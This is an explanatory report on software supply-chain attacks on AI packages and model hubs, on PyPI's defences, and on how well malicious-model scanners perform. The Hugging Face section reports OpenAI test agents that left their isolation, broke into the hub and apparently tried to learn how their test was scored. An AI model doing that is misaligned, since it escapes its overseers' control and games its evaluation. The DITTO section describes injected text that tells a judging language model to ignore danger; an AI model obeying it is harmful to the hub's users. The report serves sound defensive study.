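The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the company's investigation. In May, someone put the master key for an experimental LiteLLM service into a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but didn't cancel that one. On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the service and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. With the owner's access, the attacker obtained the tokens of two more engineers.

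Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, because it wanted to deliver bug fixes to customers every day. The change removed what should have been the attacker's last obstacle, the office laptop. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Help Net Security's article, written the day after the attack, reports that LiteLLM initially suspected a recently patched flaw. LiteLLM has since warned that parts of its first updates were wrong.

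The malware ran every time Python started in an affected environment, even if the user's application never loaded LiteLLM. According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, even running Python's installer, pip, to check which version was installed would start the malware again. About four and a half hours after the theft, researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models they could use at the victims' expense.

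According to Wiz, PyPI quarantined the release after 101 minutes, and it had about 49,000 downloads. The security firm Socket puts LiteLLM's normal downloads by then at about 23 million a week, so the calculation used for March can be repeated here.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on PyPI | 152 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Downloads of the malicious versions | About 119,000 | About 49,000 |
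| Malicious downloads per minute | About 780 | About 485 |
| Normal installs per minute | About 1,700 | About 2,280 |
| Malicious share of installs | 46% | 21% |

The share fell by more than half, perhaps because more users had pinned their versions after March or set a dependency cooldown. The comparison isn't exact because PyPI supplied the March count, while Wiz took the October count from ClickPy, a separate service. The October count also excludes the container images, which distributed the malicious build until 14:20 UTC, an hour after PyPI's quarantine.

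TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies detected the October release within six minutes. If downloads came at a steady rate, only about 2,900 of the 49,000 would have happened by then. If the six-minute figure is right, most of the exposure came after detection, while people were analysing the malware, reporting it and acting on the reports. Better scanners would have done little to shorten the period after detection.

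### Other compromised AI packages

Attackers have also reached users of well-known AI software without breaking into the publisher's accounts. In December 2022, test versions of PyTorch depended on a package named `torchtriton`, which the PyTorch team kept on its own server. Someone registered the same name on PyPI, and pip installed that package instead. People who installed the test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received a program that collected files and login keys from their machines. The stable version was not affected. The PyTorch team renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI.

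In December 2024 attackers added a cryptocurrency miner to four releases of Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images. They got into its automated build by submitting a proposed change with a branch name that the build treated as a command. They published the first two malicious releases through the project's existing Trusted Publishers setup, and the other two with an old PyPI token that the project had not deleted.

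More cases in 2026 involved lightning, a framework for training models, and xinference, software for running them. *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026) lists both alongside LiteLLM and Telnyx. Larson works on security at the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, and his slides describe a move from typosquats to "packages everybody installs". They also mention num2words, a small tool for writing numbers as words, which is installed more than 300,000 times a day through other packages, so few of its users would think to check it.

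In May 2026 the security company Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of them `mistralai`, the official package of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM also connects its users to Mistral's models, but it was not affected because it sends requests to Mistral directly and doesn't install the package. Leaving out a dependency protects software from any malware the dependency might later contain.

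### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A hijacked package affects the users of one project. An intruder inside a hub could, in principle, affect anything stored there.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, supposedly in isolation, broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

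Willison (2026) linked to a commentary that questioned in its title whether this was the first known runaway AI agent or a very bad marketing stunt. A later investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, makes a stunt hard to believe. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was more likely to learn how the test would score them than to steal the answers.

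An agent trying to understand its own test has little reason to tamper with anyone's weights, which is some reassurance to people who download models. But motive is weak evidence that the files are unchanged, and METR was studying the agents' behaviour rather than auditing the hub's contents. Anyone who had recorded a model's hash before 11 July could compare it with the hash of the hub's copy to find out whether that model had changed. Without an earlier hash or another trusted copy, users have to rely on the hub's own investigation.

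### What logins and signatures can prove

Since the beginning of 2024, PyPI has required two-factor authentication for everyone who publishes. This helps when someone steals a password, but the LiteLLM attackers didn't have to log in to PyPI in March because they had a token that lets automated builds publish without a person present. PyPI also recommends two-factor authentication on GitHub and e-mail accounts, but the October attacker had tokens for GitHub too.

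Trusted Publishers address stolen PyPI tokens more directly, because each release gets its own credential, which soon expires. Larson's slides list six package registries with this feature and no model hub. Trusted Publishers would have made the March attack considerably harder, because LiteLLM's build would have had no long-lived PyPI token to steal. They could not stop the October attack, in which the attacker controlled the build itself. Both the credential for version 1.107.0 and the proof that LiteLLM's pipeline had requested it were genuine.

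An attestation records which build produced a file. If a project normally publishes with attestations and a release arrives without one, users have a reason to be suspicious. In the October attack, the attacker made the build take its code from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real repository, `BerriAI/litellm`. Socket found the false name in the container image's build records. A program that compared this name with the expected one could have rejected the image without having to detect malware, but someone has to specify the expected name in advance and run the check before installing.

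Model signing applies the same idea to trained models. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model and signs the list, and the user's software checks the files against it before loading them. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a model-signing tool in April 2025. A signature would reveal a change made by an intruder at a hub, provided the publisher keeps the signing key elsewhere. It would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when the publisher signed them, and Mir2k could have signed its models too, including the version with the malicious chat template.

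After October, LiteLLM first replaced its stored signing key and then, in November, moved to a signing method with no stored key. This leaves no stored key for an attacker to steal, but anyone who controls the release process can still use it to sign a malicious version.

In July 2026 PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). A release can contain many files, for instance one for each operating system, and publishers used to be able to add new ones years later. An attacker with a stolen token could therefore have added a malicious file to an old, trusted version, and someone who had pinned that version number might then have received it. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method, and thought this was only because attackers hadn't realised it was possible.

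The idea of blocking new files on old PyPI releases had been around since January 2024. According to *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*, LinuxBot's repost of an article from the news site LWN, the discussion stalled because some projects add files to old releases when a new version of Python comes out. It resumed after the attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx. In the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, participants queried PyPI's database to count the projects that had added files after one, two, three, seven and 14 days. One contributor argued that people need only days to repair a botched release.

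The limit is useful, but it would not have stopped the attacks on LiteLLM or Telnyx, because the attackers published new versions. It also leaves two weeks in which an attacker can add a file to a recent release. PyPI tells users not to rely on the limit yet, because there is no agreed way for software to check whether a release is closed.

Users can get stronger protection from a lock file, which records each package file's hash as well as its version number. An installer that enforces the hashes will reject any file added after the lock file was made. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce a lock file, because it records only names and version numbers. A lock file doesn't show whether the original files were safe, so a developer who created one during the 152 minutes in March could have locked in the malware.

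## What checking can achieve, in arithmetic and in the words of registry administrators

Signatures and lock files show where a file came from and whether it has changed. Finding out whether it is harmful requires checking its contents, and the largest libraries receive too many files for people to check. Scanners can check them instead, but because nearly all uploads are harmless, even an accurate scanner can flag more harmless files than harmful ones.

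### How rarity affects precision

Precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious, follows from three numbers:

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the prevalence (the share of items that are malicious), d is the detection rate (the share of malicious items that the scanner flags) and f is the false positive rate. The two examples below assume the scanner flags every malicious item, so they show the highest possible precision at each false positive rate.

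In 2025 PyPI took in 3.9 million new files and processed more than 2,000 malware reports. PyPI doesn't report how many files were malicious, so the first example assumes 2,000, one for each report. The second example uses Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face in November 2026, which found five malicious repositories among 3,273,389.

| | PyPI files, 2025 | Hugging Face repositories, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
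| Malicious items | 2,000 (assumed) | 5 |
| False alarms at a 0.1% false positive rate | About 3,900 | About 3,270 |
| Precision at 0.1% | 34% | 0.15% |
| False alarms at a 0.001% false positive rate | About 39 | About 33 |
| Precision at 0.001% | 98% | 13% |

The assumption about PyPI could make the count of malicious files too high, because several people may report the same package, as 13 did with LiteLLM, or too low, because some malware may go unnoticed. With 1,000 malicious files, precision at the 0.1% false-positive rate would fall to 20%, and with 4,000 it would rise to 51%. At the 0.001% rate, it would stay above 95% in both cases.

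The Hugging Face example is less robust, because the five repositories all held one kind of file, and a scanner that looked for every kind of malware would have more to find. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* reports a 2026 scan that found 23 malicious files among 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models, or about one in 3,400, compared with one in 650,000.

About half of a scanner's alerts are right when its false positive rate equals the prevalence multiplied by the detection rate. That false positive rate is about 0.05% for the PyPI example and about 0.00015% for the five repositories, or one false alarm per 650,000 harmless items.

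Whether 13% precision is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. A researcher could review 38 flagged repositories in a day or two and would be glad to find five malicious ones, but a hub that automatically blocked all 38 would be blocking 33 harmless ones.

In *MALGUARD*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that 99.6% of a scanner's alerts were right on a prepared dataset with roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless packages, but only 78% were right on live uploads. For the live test, they ran the scanner on 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. It flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test projects and six were pranks.

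Precision fell even though the scanner wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless packages. It flagged about 0.05% of them among live uploads, while the results on the prepared dataset imply about 0.4%. The rate was probably higher on the dataset because its harmless packages were all popular ones, which tend to contain more code and therefore more functions that look risky. The live test can't show how many malicious packages the scanner missed, because the reviewers examined only the packages it had flagged.

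### What PyPI's administrators wanted

PyPI introduced automatic malware checks in 2020, and its administrators switched them off two years later. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022), later published as *Bad Snakes*, investigated what a registry would need from such checks.

In July and August 2022 they interviewed three people for about an hour each. Two belonged to PyPI's maintainer community and had built or run the checks, and the third was an academic who studied malware in open-source software. The sample is small, but fewer than ten people worked directly on malware scanning at PyPI. The interviewees described a registry that depended heavily on volunteers, so their answers may not apply to a company like Hugging Face.

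The interviewees considered even a 0.01% false positive rate too high. They wanted at most 0.001% for a check that only alerts administrators, and a lower rate for one that blocks publication. A blocking check would also need an appeal process, and it would have to finish within seconds because publishers expect a package to be available immediately.

Their main reason was lack of time. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week responding to malware reports and about a minute on each alert. PyPI was already removing about 20 malicious packages a week, which left no time for false alarms.

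The limit of 0.001% is stricter than these figures seem to require. PyPI had about 20,000 new releases a week, so a 0.01% rate would have meant only two false alarms a week. But a harmless package that breaks a scanner's rule will probably break it again with every release, so false alarms would fall repeatedly on the same developers, and a blocking check would lock them out. The limit is best read as the administrators' judgement of what they would tolerate.

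They worried much less about misses. They didn't believe any automatic system could catch most attacks, and they expected a skilled attacker to get past any scanner they installed. They wanted help with the steady stream of crude uploads, and a scanner that catches only some of those still saves work. They also said that many malicious packages had almost no downloads, excluding those by servers that copy the whole registry, so they preferred to spend their time on other security projects.

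That last argument was reasonable for new packages with misspelt names. It is much weaker for an attack on an established package like LiteLLM, where one miss led to more than 119,000 downloads in two and a half hours.

### How the scanners performed

Vu and colleagues also tested three scanners that look for suspicious code: PyPI's own checks, Microsoft's OSS Detect Backdoor and the research tool Bandit4Mal. They ran each on 168 known malicious packages, 1,430 popular packages and 986 picked at random. They treated the popular and random packages as harmless, since checking 45 million lines of code by hand was impossible. Each scanner first read only `setup.py`, a script that can run during installation, and then every Python file.

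The table shows the share of packages in which Vu and colleagues got at least one alert.

| | PyPI's checks | OSS Detect Backdoor | Bandit4Mal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, `setup.py` only | 58.9% | 50.6% | 66.7% |
| Popular, `setup.py` only | 33.2% | 41.7% | 79.5% |
| Random, `setup.py` only | 14.9% | 33.1% | 70.2% |
| Malicious, all Python files | 85.7% | 85.1% | 90.5% |
| Popular, all Python files | 94.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
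| Random, all Python files | 67.8% | 77.2% | 84.6% |

All three scanners flagged popular packages more often than malicious ones when they checked all the Python files. Popular packages are larger and do more, and ordinary software routinely does much of what malware does, such as starting another program.

The check with the lowest false positive rate in the table, 14.9%, would raise nearly 3,000 false alarms on 20,000 releases a week and flag about 12 of the 20 malicious packages. An administrator spending a minute on each alert would need about 50 hours a week to review them.

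Requiring more alerts before flagging a package didn't solve the problem. PyPI's checks never raised more than three alerts on the `setup.py` of a malicious package, so a threshold of four would have missed all the malware, while some harmless packages had dozens of alerts. Among the individual rules, network connections in the installation script were a better sign of malware than starting a new process, which was about equally common in all three groups of packages.

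The test results are fair for those three tools in 2022 but not for malware scanning in general. Vu and colleagues had to leave out commercial scanners whose code or rules were secret, and they combined alerts only by counting them. The scanner that Gao and colleagues tested three years later had a far lower false positive rate on live uploads, 0.05%, but that is still 50 times the limit PyPI's administrators named.

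### What PyPI has changed since 2022

The administrators interviewed already had a working alternative to running their own scanner. Security companies and independent researchers scanned PyPI, sorted through the false alarms and reported what was left, and in return they got publicity. A researcher who is paid to hunt for malware can tolerate a false positive rate of 15%, at least for a while. The administrators were wary of paying for reports, because someone might upload malware in order to "find" it.

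PyPI still relies on this arrangement. It said in April 2026 that it gets 700 to 800 new projects a day and works with researchers who scan regularly and report through special channels. Most of its changes since the interviews make those reports quicker to send and safer to act on.

Researchers used to report malware to PyPI by e-mail. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) announced a reporting button on each project's page, visible only to logged-in users so that PyPI can track reports and prevent abuse.

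PyPI introduced quarantine in August 2024. Until then, administrators' main response to a report was to delete the project, which they could rarely undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that administrators can manage a quarantine from a phone at night or on holiday. Because they can also lift it, a false alarm does less harm, though it still does some. In the 2024 design, quarantine hid the whole project, so a mistake about one release would also have stopped people from installing earlier ones.

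By the end of 2024, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one. Its owner had broken PyPI's rules by disguising the code, and then fixed the violation. Administrators chose which reported projects to quarantine, so these figures don't mean that over 99% of reports were right.

PyPI, which then had one full-time security employee, proposed automatically quarantining any project reported by two trusted reporters, or by one trusted reporter and one ordinary user. The feature was running by March 2026, when it quarantined Telnyx, but PyPI's report on that attack doesn't give the final rule.

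Requiring two reports can greatly reduce false alarms. If two scanners each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless packages, and their errors are unrelated, both will flag the same harmless package only 0.0001% of the time. In practice their errors are related, since the same odd but harmless code tends to trigger both. Requiring two reports also misses more malware. If each scanner catches 80% of malware, both could flag as little as 60% of it.

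PyPI's typosquatting check, added in 2025, examines package names instead of code. Vu and colleagues had suggested checking both, because suspicious code in a package with a suspicious name is stronger evidence than either alone.

### Why no scanner can always be right

Better engineering can lower error rates, but it can't produce a scanner that is right about every program. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved this for viruses, which he defined as programs that infect other programs. The proof is short:

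1. Suppose a detector can always tell whether a program is a virus.
2. Someone writes a program that runs the detector on itself.
3. If the detector answers "virus", the program does nothing.
4. If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects other programs.

The detector is wrong either way, so no such detector can exist. The same argument works if the program in step 4 steals passwords instead. Rice's theorem of 1951 extends this result to every question about a program's behaviour except those with the same answer for all programs.

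The proof rules out only a detector that answers correctly for every possible program. As Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". A scanner may still be right about nearly all the programs people actually upload. It can also avoid one type of error altogether, for instance by refusing everything it can't show to be safe, if users accept that it will refuse some harmless files too.

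Libraries can also restrict what a file can do. In the summary of his 1984 paper, Cohen listed three kinds of system that could be protected from viruses: those that limit sharing and how far information can spread, those with no sharing, and those that don't treat information as general-purpose programs. He thought only the first was of practical interest. The third has since become practical for model weights, which are lists of numbers and don't have to be treated as programs.

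A safetensors loader only needs to check that the header is well formed and matches the data. A program can always do this correctly, so Cohen's proof doesn't apply. An allowlist for pickle files also makes checking easier, since the scanner doesn't have to predict what an unfamiliar function would do. Neither method can detect a backdoor in the weights.

PyPI has restricted formats for similar reasons. When uv, a popular installer, was found to unpack some ZIP archives differently from other tools, PyPI introduced limits on such archives. Without them, a scanner could inspect one set of files while the installer unpacked another. PyPI can enforce these limits, and its rule against adding files to releases more than 14 days old, without deciding whether anyone meant harm.

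### Testing a file before uploading it

Cohen's self-contradicting program is a mathematical device, but real attackers can also consult the detector first. ClamAV and Picklescan are free to download, so an attacker can test malware against them, change it until neither scanner detects it, and then publish it. If each new version had an independent 90% chance of being caught, the attacker would need ten attempts on average, and nobody else would see the failed ones.

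A scanner's detection rate on old malware is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will stop an attacker who has prepared for the scanner. Vu and colleagues' interviewees said they had little interest in this arms race. The nullifAI models, which Picklescan missed, may be an example of such preparation. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) estimates from screenshots that the models went unnoticed for more than eight months.

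Scanners also lose accuracy without anyone trying to evade them, because malware changes. Gao and colleagues trained several detectors on malicious packages from 2021 and 2022. One standard method caught 80% of malware from that period but only 53% from 2024. They also tried to fool their own scanner by adding harmless files to malicious packages, and its results got only moderately worse. But they had first retrained the scanner on the altered packages, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would handle alterations that weren't in its training data.

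The main defense against attackers who test their submissions in advance is to use several checks that look for different things. Attackers can't test against a security company's private scanner as easily as against a public one, and a change that gets past one check may still be caught by another.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* describes attackers who distributed a malicious Android app through a Hugging Face repository. They built a slightly different version about every 15 minutes so that its hash would not match any known malware, and the repository had more than 6,000 commits in about 29 days. According to the security company Bitdefender, all the versions still behaved alike, requested the same kinds of permission and communicated in similar ways. An automated build can change a hash in a few minutes, but changing those shared traits would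 mean rewriting much of the malware.

Some checks remain useful even when the attacker knows exactly how they work. After the Mir2k attack, the developer who found the models released a free program called GGUF Radar. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) describes it as looking for hidden programs and suspicious instructions in model files. An attacker can test files against it, and may well find wording for a chat template that it doesn't detect. But the attacker can't disguise extra data after the end of the model, and so has to hide the program elsewhere.

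Rescans can catch malware that passed the first check. When Hugging Face improved Picklescan after the nullifAI report, a rescan could apply the new rules to files that had been on the hub for months. Rescans are also necessary when a publisher changes a file after upload, as Mir2k did with its chat templates. They don't have to use much bandwidth. 黃 reports that GGUF Radar can inspect the beginning and end of a model on Hugging Face without downloading the several gigabytes in between.

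How much a rescan hinders an attacker depends on how long the attack takes. Mir2k needed its models to stay up for days while people downloaded them, so a daily rescan for data after the end of the file could have exposed them before the templates changed. The LiteLLM attackers needed only a couple of hours in March 2026, so a scan the next morning would have come too late.

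## Controlled tests of scanners that look for malicious code

In a controlled test, researchers run a scanner on files they already know to be harmless or malicious. This lets them measure the detection rate, which they can't do by testing on live uploads. The tests below mostly involve pickle files that run code when loaded.

Several of these tests use the same collection of files, which Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled in *PickleBall*. It contains 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. The harmless models came from Hugging Face, belonged to 16 software libraries, and each had at least 100 downloads a month. Two earlier scanners had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to evade scanners.

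### Denylist scanners

Picklescan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, and ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, rely mainly on denylists. They unpack the file if necessary, list the functions its pickle data would import, and raise an alert if any is on the denylist.

ModelScan missed nine of the 84 malicious files. Five used functions that weren't on its list of dangerous ones. Three loaded the harmful part from elsewhere at run time, so the scanner had no dangerous function to find. The ninth contained an early "stop" instruction, where ModelScan stopped reading. Python would have stopped there too, so this file was harmless unless another malicious file loaded the rest of it.

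In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran Picklescan on the same collection, and the scanner missed five malicious models. Both scanners wrongly flagged 16 of the 252 harmless models (6.3%) because of `getattr`, a Python function that retrieves a named part of an object. Attackers can use `getattr` to reach dangerous functions, but many genuine models can't load without it. A denylist contains only the function's name, so its maintainers have to choose between flagging those models and letting some attacks through.

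The false positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless models the testers choose. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Picklescan on a larger collection with 959 harmless models, and it wrongly flagged 28.7% of those it could read. The collection included 685 files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and 21 that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, but the team found nothing malicious in any of them. These files are harder cases than a random selection of popular models.

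ModelScan completed its analysis on only 79.3% of the files in that collection. Qin and colleagues excluded unreadable files from the error rates, which is reasonable for comparing verdicts, but a hub that uses the scanner still has to decide what to do with the files it can't analyze.

### An allowlist for each library

PyTorch's default loader uses one short allowlist for every model. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained at least one model this loader would block. Some developers avoid this by turning off the protection. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so whenever it loads one of its own models.

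PickleBall creates a separate allowlist for each library:

1. The user specifies the library and the type of model that the file should contain.
2. PickleBall reads the library's source code, starting with the definition of that type.
3. If the definition names a function for rebuilding the object, PickleBall adds that function to the list of calls it will permit.
4. Otherwise, PickleBall allows the file to fetch the type itself, and examines its variants and each of its parts in the same way.
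5. When the file loads, PickleBall blocks any call that isn't on the list. If the file fetches something else that isn't allowed, PickleBall supplies an empty stand-in, which causes an error only if the model tries to use it.

The last step makes PickleBall less strict without letting forbidden code run. Many models contain information left over from training, such as the training program's settings, that they never use again.

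PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, whichever library's allowlist it used. It loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8%), and these models gave the same results as without protection. PyTorch's default loader also blocked all the malicious files, but it loaded only 157 of the harmless models (62.3%).

Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were models from two versions of YOLO, a family of programs for recognising objects in images. Their files refer to some functions by a shortened name that doesn't match the one in the allowlist. This naming problem accounts for most of the overall failure rate of 20%. From the other 14 libraries, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189 models, or 96%. The naming problem is still serious, because people downloaded the tested models for the newer YOLO version 38.4 million times in March 2025.

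Creating an allowlist took a median of 14 seconds and only has to be repeated when the library changes. But the team first had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand so that its analysis software could read them. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack that does harm by combining permitted functions, though they leave open whether one is possible.

PickleBall trusts the library's own code, so it would not have protected people who installed the compromised Ultralytics releases of December 2024. The malware was in the package that loads the models.

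### Classifiers trained on file features

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) describes a scanner that calculates what fraction of a pickle file's instructions are of each type. A classifier learns from labelled examples which mixtures are typical of malicious files. The method uses no lists of functions, needs no information about the library that made the model, and takes less than a millisecond per file.

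However, the classifier doesn't take into account which functions the file calls. A small file made only to run a command has an unusual mixture of instructions, but adding one harmful call to a large genuine model hardly changes the mixture. The method is therefore likely to work better on crude uploads than on carefully altered copies of real models.

The team collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face and set some aside for testing. The best classifier detected 87.5% of the malicious test files and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. The detection rate would match 14 detections among 16 malicious files, and if the test set was that small, one more miss would have lowered the rate to 81%.

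The same classifier did much worse on PickleBall's collection, where it detected 93% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged about 39% of the harmless ones. This is probably because harmless models from these libraries have different mixtures of instructions from those it had learned. A hub would have the same problem whenever a new library became popular.

Ohayon and colleagues nevertheless report that SafePickle outperformed PickleBall on this collection, with an F1 score of 81 against 76. F1 combines the detection rate and precision. But their table shows that PickleBall detected more of the malicious files and wrongly blocked fewer of the harmless ones. A method that does worse on both measures can't have a higher F1 score on the same files, so they can't have calculated the two scores the same way.

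In another test, SafePickle detected all nine malicious files that the team had packaged in unusual ways, based on earlier research, to stop scanners from reading them. The packaging doesn't alter the pickle instructions inside, so a program that can unpack the file can still count them.

### Running the model and recording what it does

Ali and Case developed ModelShield, which runs each model and watches its system calls. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to another computer. The procedure has four main steps:

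1. ModelShield identifies the file format and prepares a suitable input, such as a random image for a model that classifies pictures.
2. It loads the model in a test environment and runs it on that input, tagging each operation.
3. The operating system records the resulting system calls with their tags. The tags also follow any other programs that the model starts, so ModelShield can separate the model's activity from everything else on the machine.
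4. ModelShield compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour.

ModelShield looks for a pattern of credential theft in which a model opens a file that holds credentials, reads it, connects to an outside server and sends data. It also checks that the amount sent roughly matches the amount read. A model that looks up a network address in a system file and then downloads its weights also opens a file and makes a connection, but it doesn't fit this pattern.

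ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless models in PickleBall's collection, because a function such as `getattr` raises no alarm unless something harmful follows. But it detected only 47 of the 84 malicious files, or 56%. Ali and Case examined the 37 misses:

| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| Ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message | 23 |
| Needed software missing from the test machine | 5 |
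| Needed Windows | 4 |
| Contained an error or needed a missing file | 4 |
| Contained no malicious code and had the wrong label | 1 |

Ali and Case argue that none of the misses was a classification error, because ModelShield recognised all the malicious behaviour it observed. That defence is mostly fair. Leaving out the 28 files that did no harm or couldn't have done any, ModelShield detected 47 of the other 56, or 84%. After Ali and Case installed the missing software, it detected 52, or 93%.

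The remaining four were the Windows files. ModelShield runs on Linux, and this gap matters despite the small number of files because both the Open-OSS/privacy-filter script and the program hidden in the Mir2k models attacked Windows. Those attacks also needed the user to start something by hand, which an automatic test of the model wouldn't do.

Ali and Case then tested 29 published ways of evading scanners, and ModelShield detected all of them. The best of the four scanners that only read files detected 19. In 25 of these tests, the researchers used code that read a private login key because it would produce visible behaviour. The results therefore show that these disguises don't prevent detection once the harmful code runs.

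Malicious code may also not run during the test, because it waits for a certain date or input or first checks what kind of machine it is on. The second model from the ARTEX account looked for signs of a particular type of server, so it might well have done nothing on an ordinary test machine.

### Judging how a function is used

DITTO combines a safe simulation of loading with a language model's judgement. The usual framework, such as PyTorch, finds the pickle data, which prevents the mismatch between scanner and loader that helped the nullifAI models. DITTO takes over before any dangerous instruction can run and works through the file itself, recording each sensitive function and its inputs without calling the function.

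The full record is often too long to be useful, averaging about 255,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes). DITTO keeps only the steps connected to sensitive or unidentified functions, which cuts the average by 89%. It then uses a language model to determine from this shorter record whether the functions are being used to rebuild a model or for something else.

This helps with `getattr`, which one harmless YOLO model uses to retrieve the standard method for running part of the network. DITTO correctly passed that file. It flagged a malicious model that called `eval`, a function that runs text as a program, on a string containing the attacker's code.

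Qin and colleagues tested DITTO three times on their 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. It detected all 92 malicious models in every run and wrongly flagged about seven harmless ones per run, or 0.7%. When they gave the language model the full record, false alarms rose to 50, so shortening the record made the verdicts more accurate as well as faster.

DITTO's results depend on the language model it uses, which is DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano and made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. In seven of the 20 false alarms from the three runs, the default model's output described normal loading but gave a verdict of "likely malicious".

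An attacker can also write text in the file that tells the language model to ignore the danger. When Qin and colleagues tried this, DITTO still detected the attack, but they describe the test as preliminary and accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. A hub would need to test this much more thoroughly before relying on DITTO's verdict to publish files automatically.

The table gives the main results. For PickleBall and PyTorch's loader, a false positive means that a harmless model failed to load properly.

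| Tool | Test collection | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | PickleBall's | 89% | 6.3% |
| Picklescan | PickleBall's | 94% | 6.3% |
| PyTorch's default loader | PickleBall's | 100% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | PickleBall's | 100% | 20.2% |
| SafePickle, trained on other files | PickleBall's | 93% | About 39% |
| ModelShield | PickleBall's | 56% | 0% |
| DITTO | Its own, larger collection | 100% | 0.7% |

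### Test exploits uploaded to Hugging Face

A scanner can do well in a laboratory and still give users a misleading label. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested the labels directly. They had found six flaws in Keras and in Skops, a format for sharing models made with the scikit-learn library. Each flaw let a model file run code when loaded, despite both libraries' protections against this. The developers have since fixed all six.

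With Hugging Face's permission, the team uploaded an exploit for each flaw several weeks after the flaws became public. They did not try to disguise the files. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with a malicious Lambda layer, a harmless one, or none.

ClamAV reported "No issue" for every file, as expected of a general antivirus program. Picklescan classified every file as "not a pickle". This was wrong for the third Skops exploit, because Picklescan selected files by extension and skipped `.skops`. The other two scanners gave more varied results.

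| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit 1 | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras exploit 2 | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Keras exploit 3 (malicious Lambda layer, older format) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops exploit 1 | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops exploit 2 | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops exploit 3 (a pickle file) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
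| Malicious Lambda layer, newer format | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, both formats | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, both formats | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Hugging Face labelled four of the seven malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished scanning the seventh. The two "Safe" labels are the most troubling result, because none of the scanners supported the Skops format. A label such as "not scanned" would have been accurate and given users a reason to be careful.

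The final label is the most severe verdict from any scanner. This helped with the first Keras exploit, which only Protect AI's scanner detected as unsafe. But it also lets one scanner's mistake get a harmless file flagged, as happened with both harmless Lambda models. Protect AI's scanner labeled the harmless Lambda layer suspicious and passed the malicious one in the newer format.

The labels matter because people trust them. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable using a hub with built-in scanners. The sample was small and came partly from social media, so the exact share means little.

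Eleven uploads are too few to estimate how often Hugging Face's scanners fail, and the exploits targeted flaws that the researchers had found themselves. The experiment does show that known exploits for an unsupported format could get a reassuring label. Hugging Face's scanners may have improved since.

### The cost of running every model

ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model. Düzgün's scan in November 2026 counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. At the median time, one pass through them would take:

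3,273,389 × 12.3 seconds ≈ 40.3 million seconds ≈ 466 machine-days

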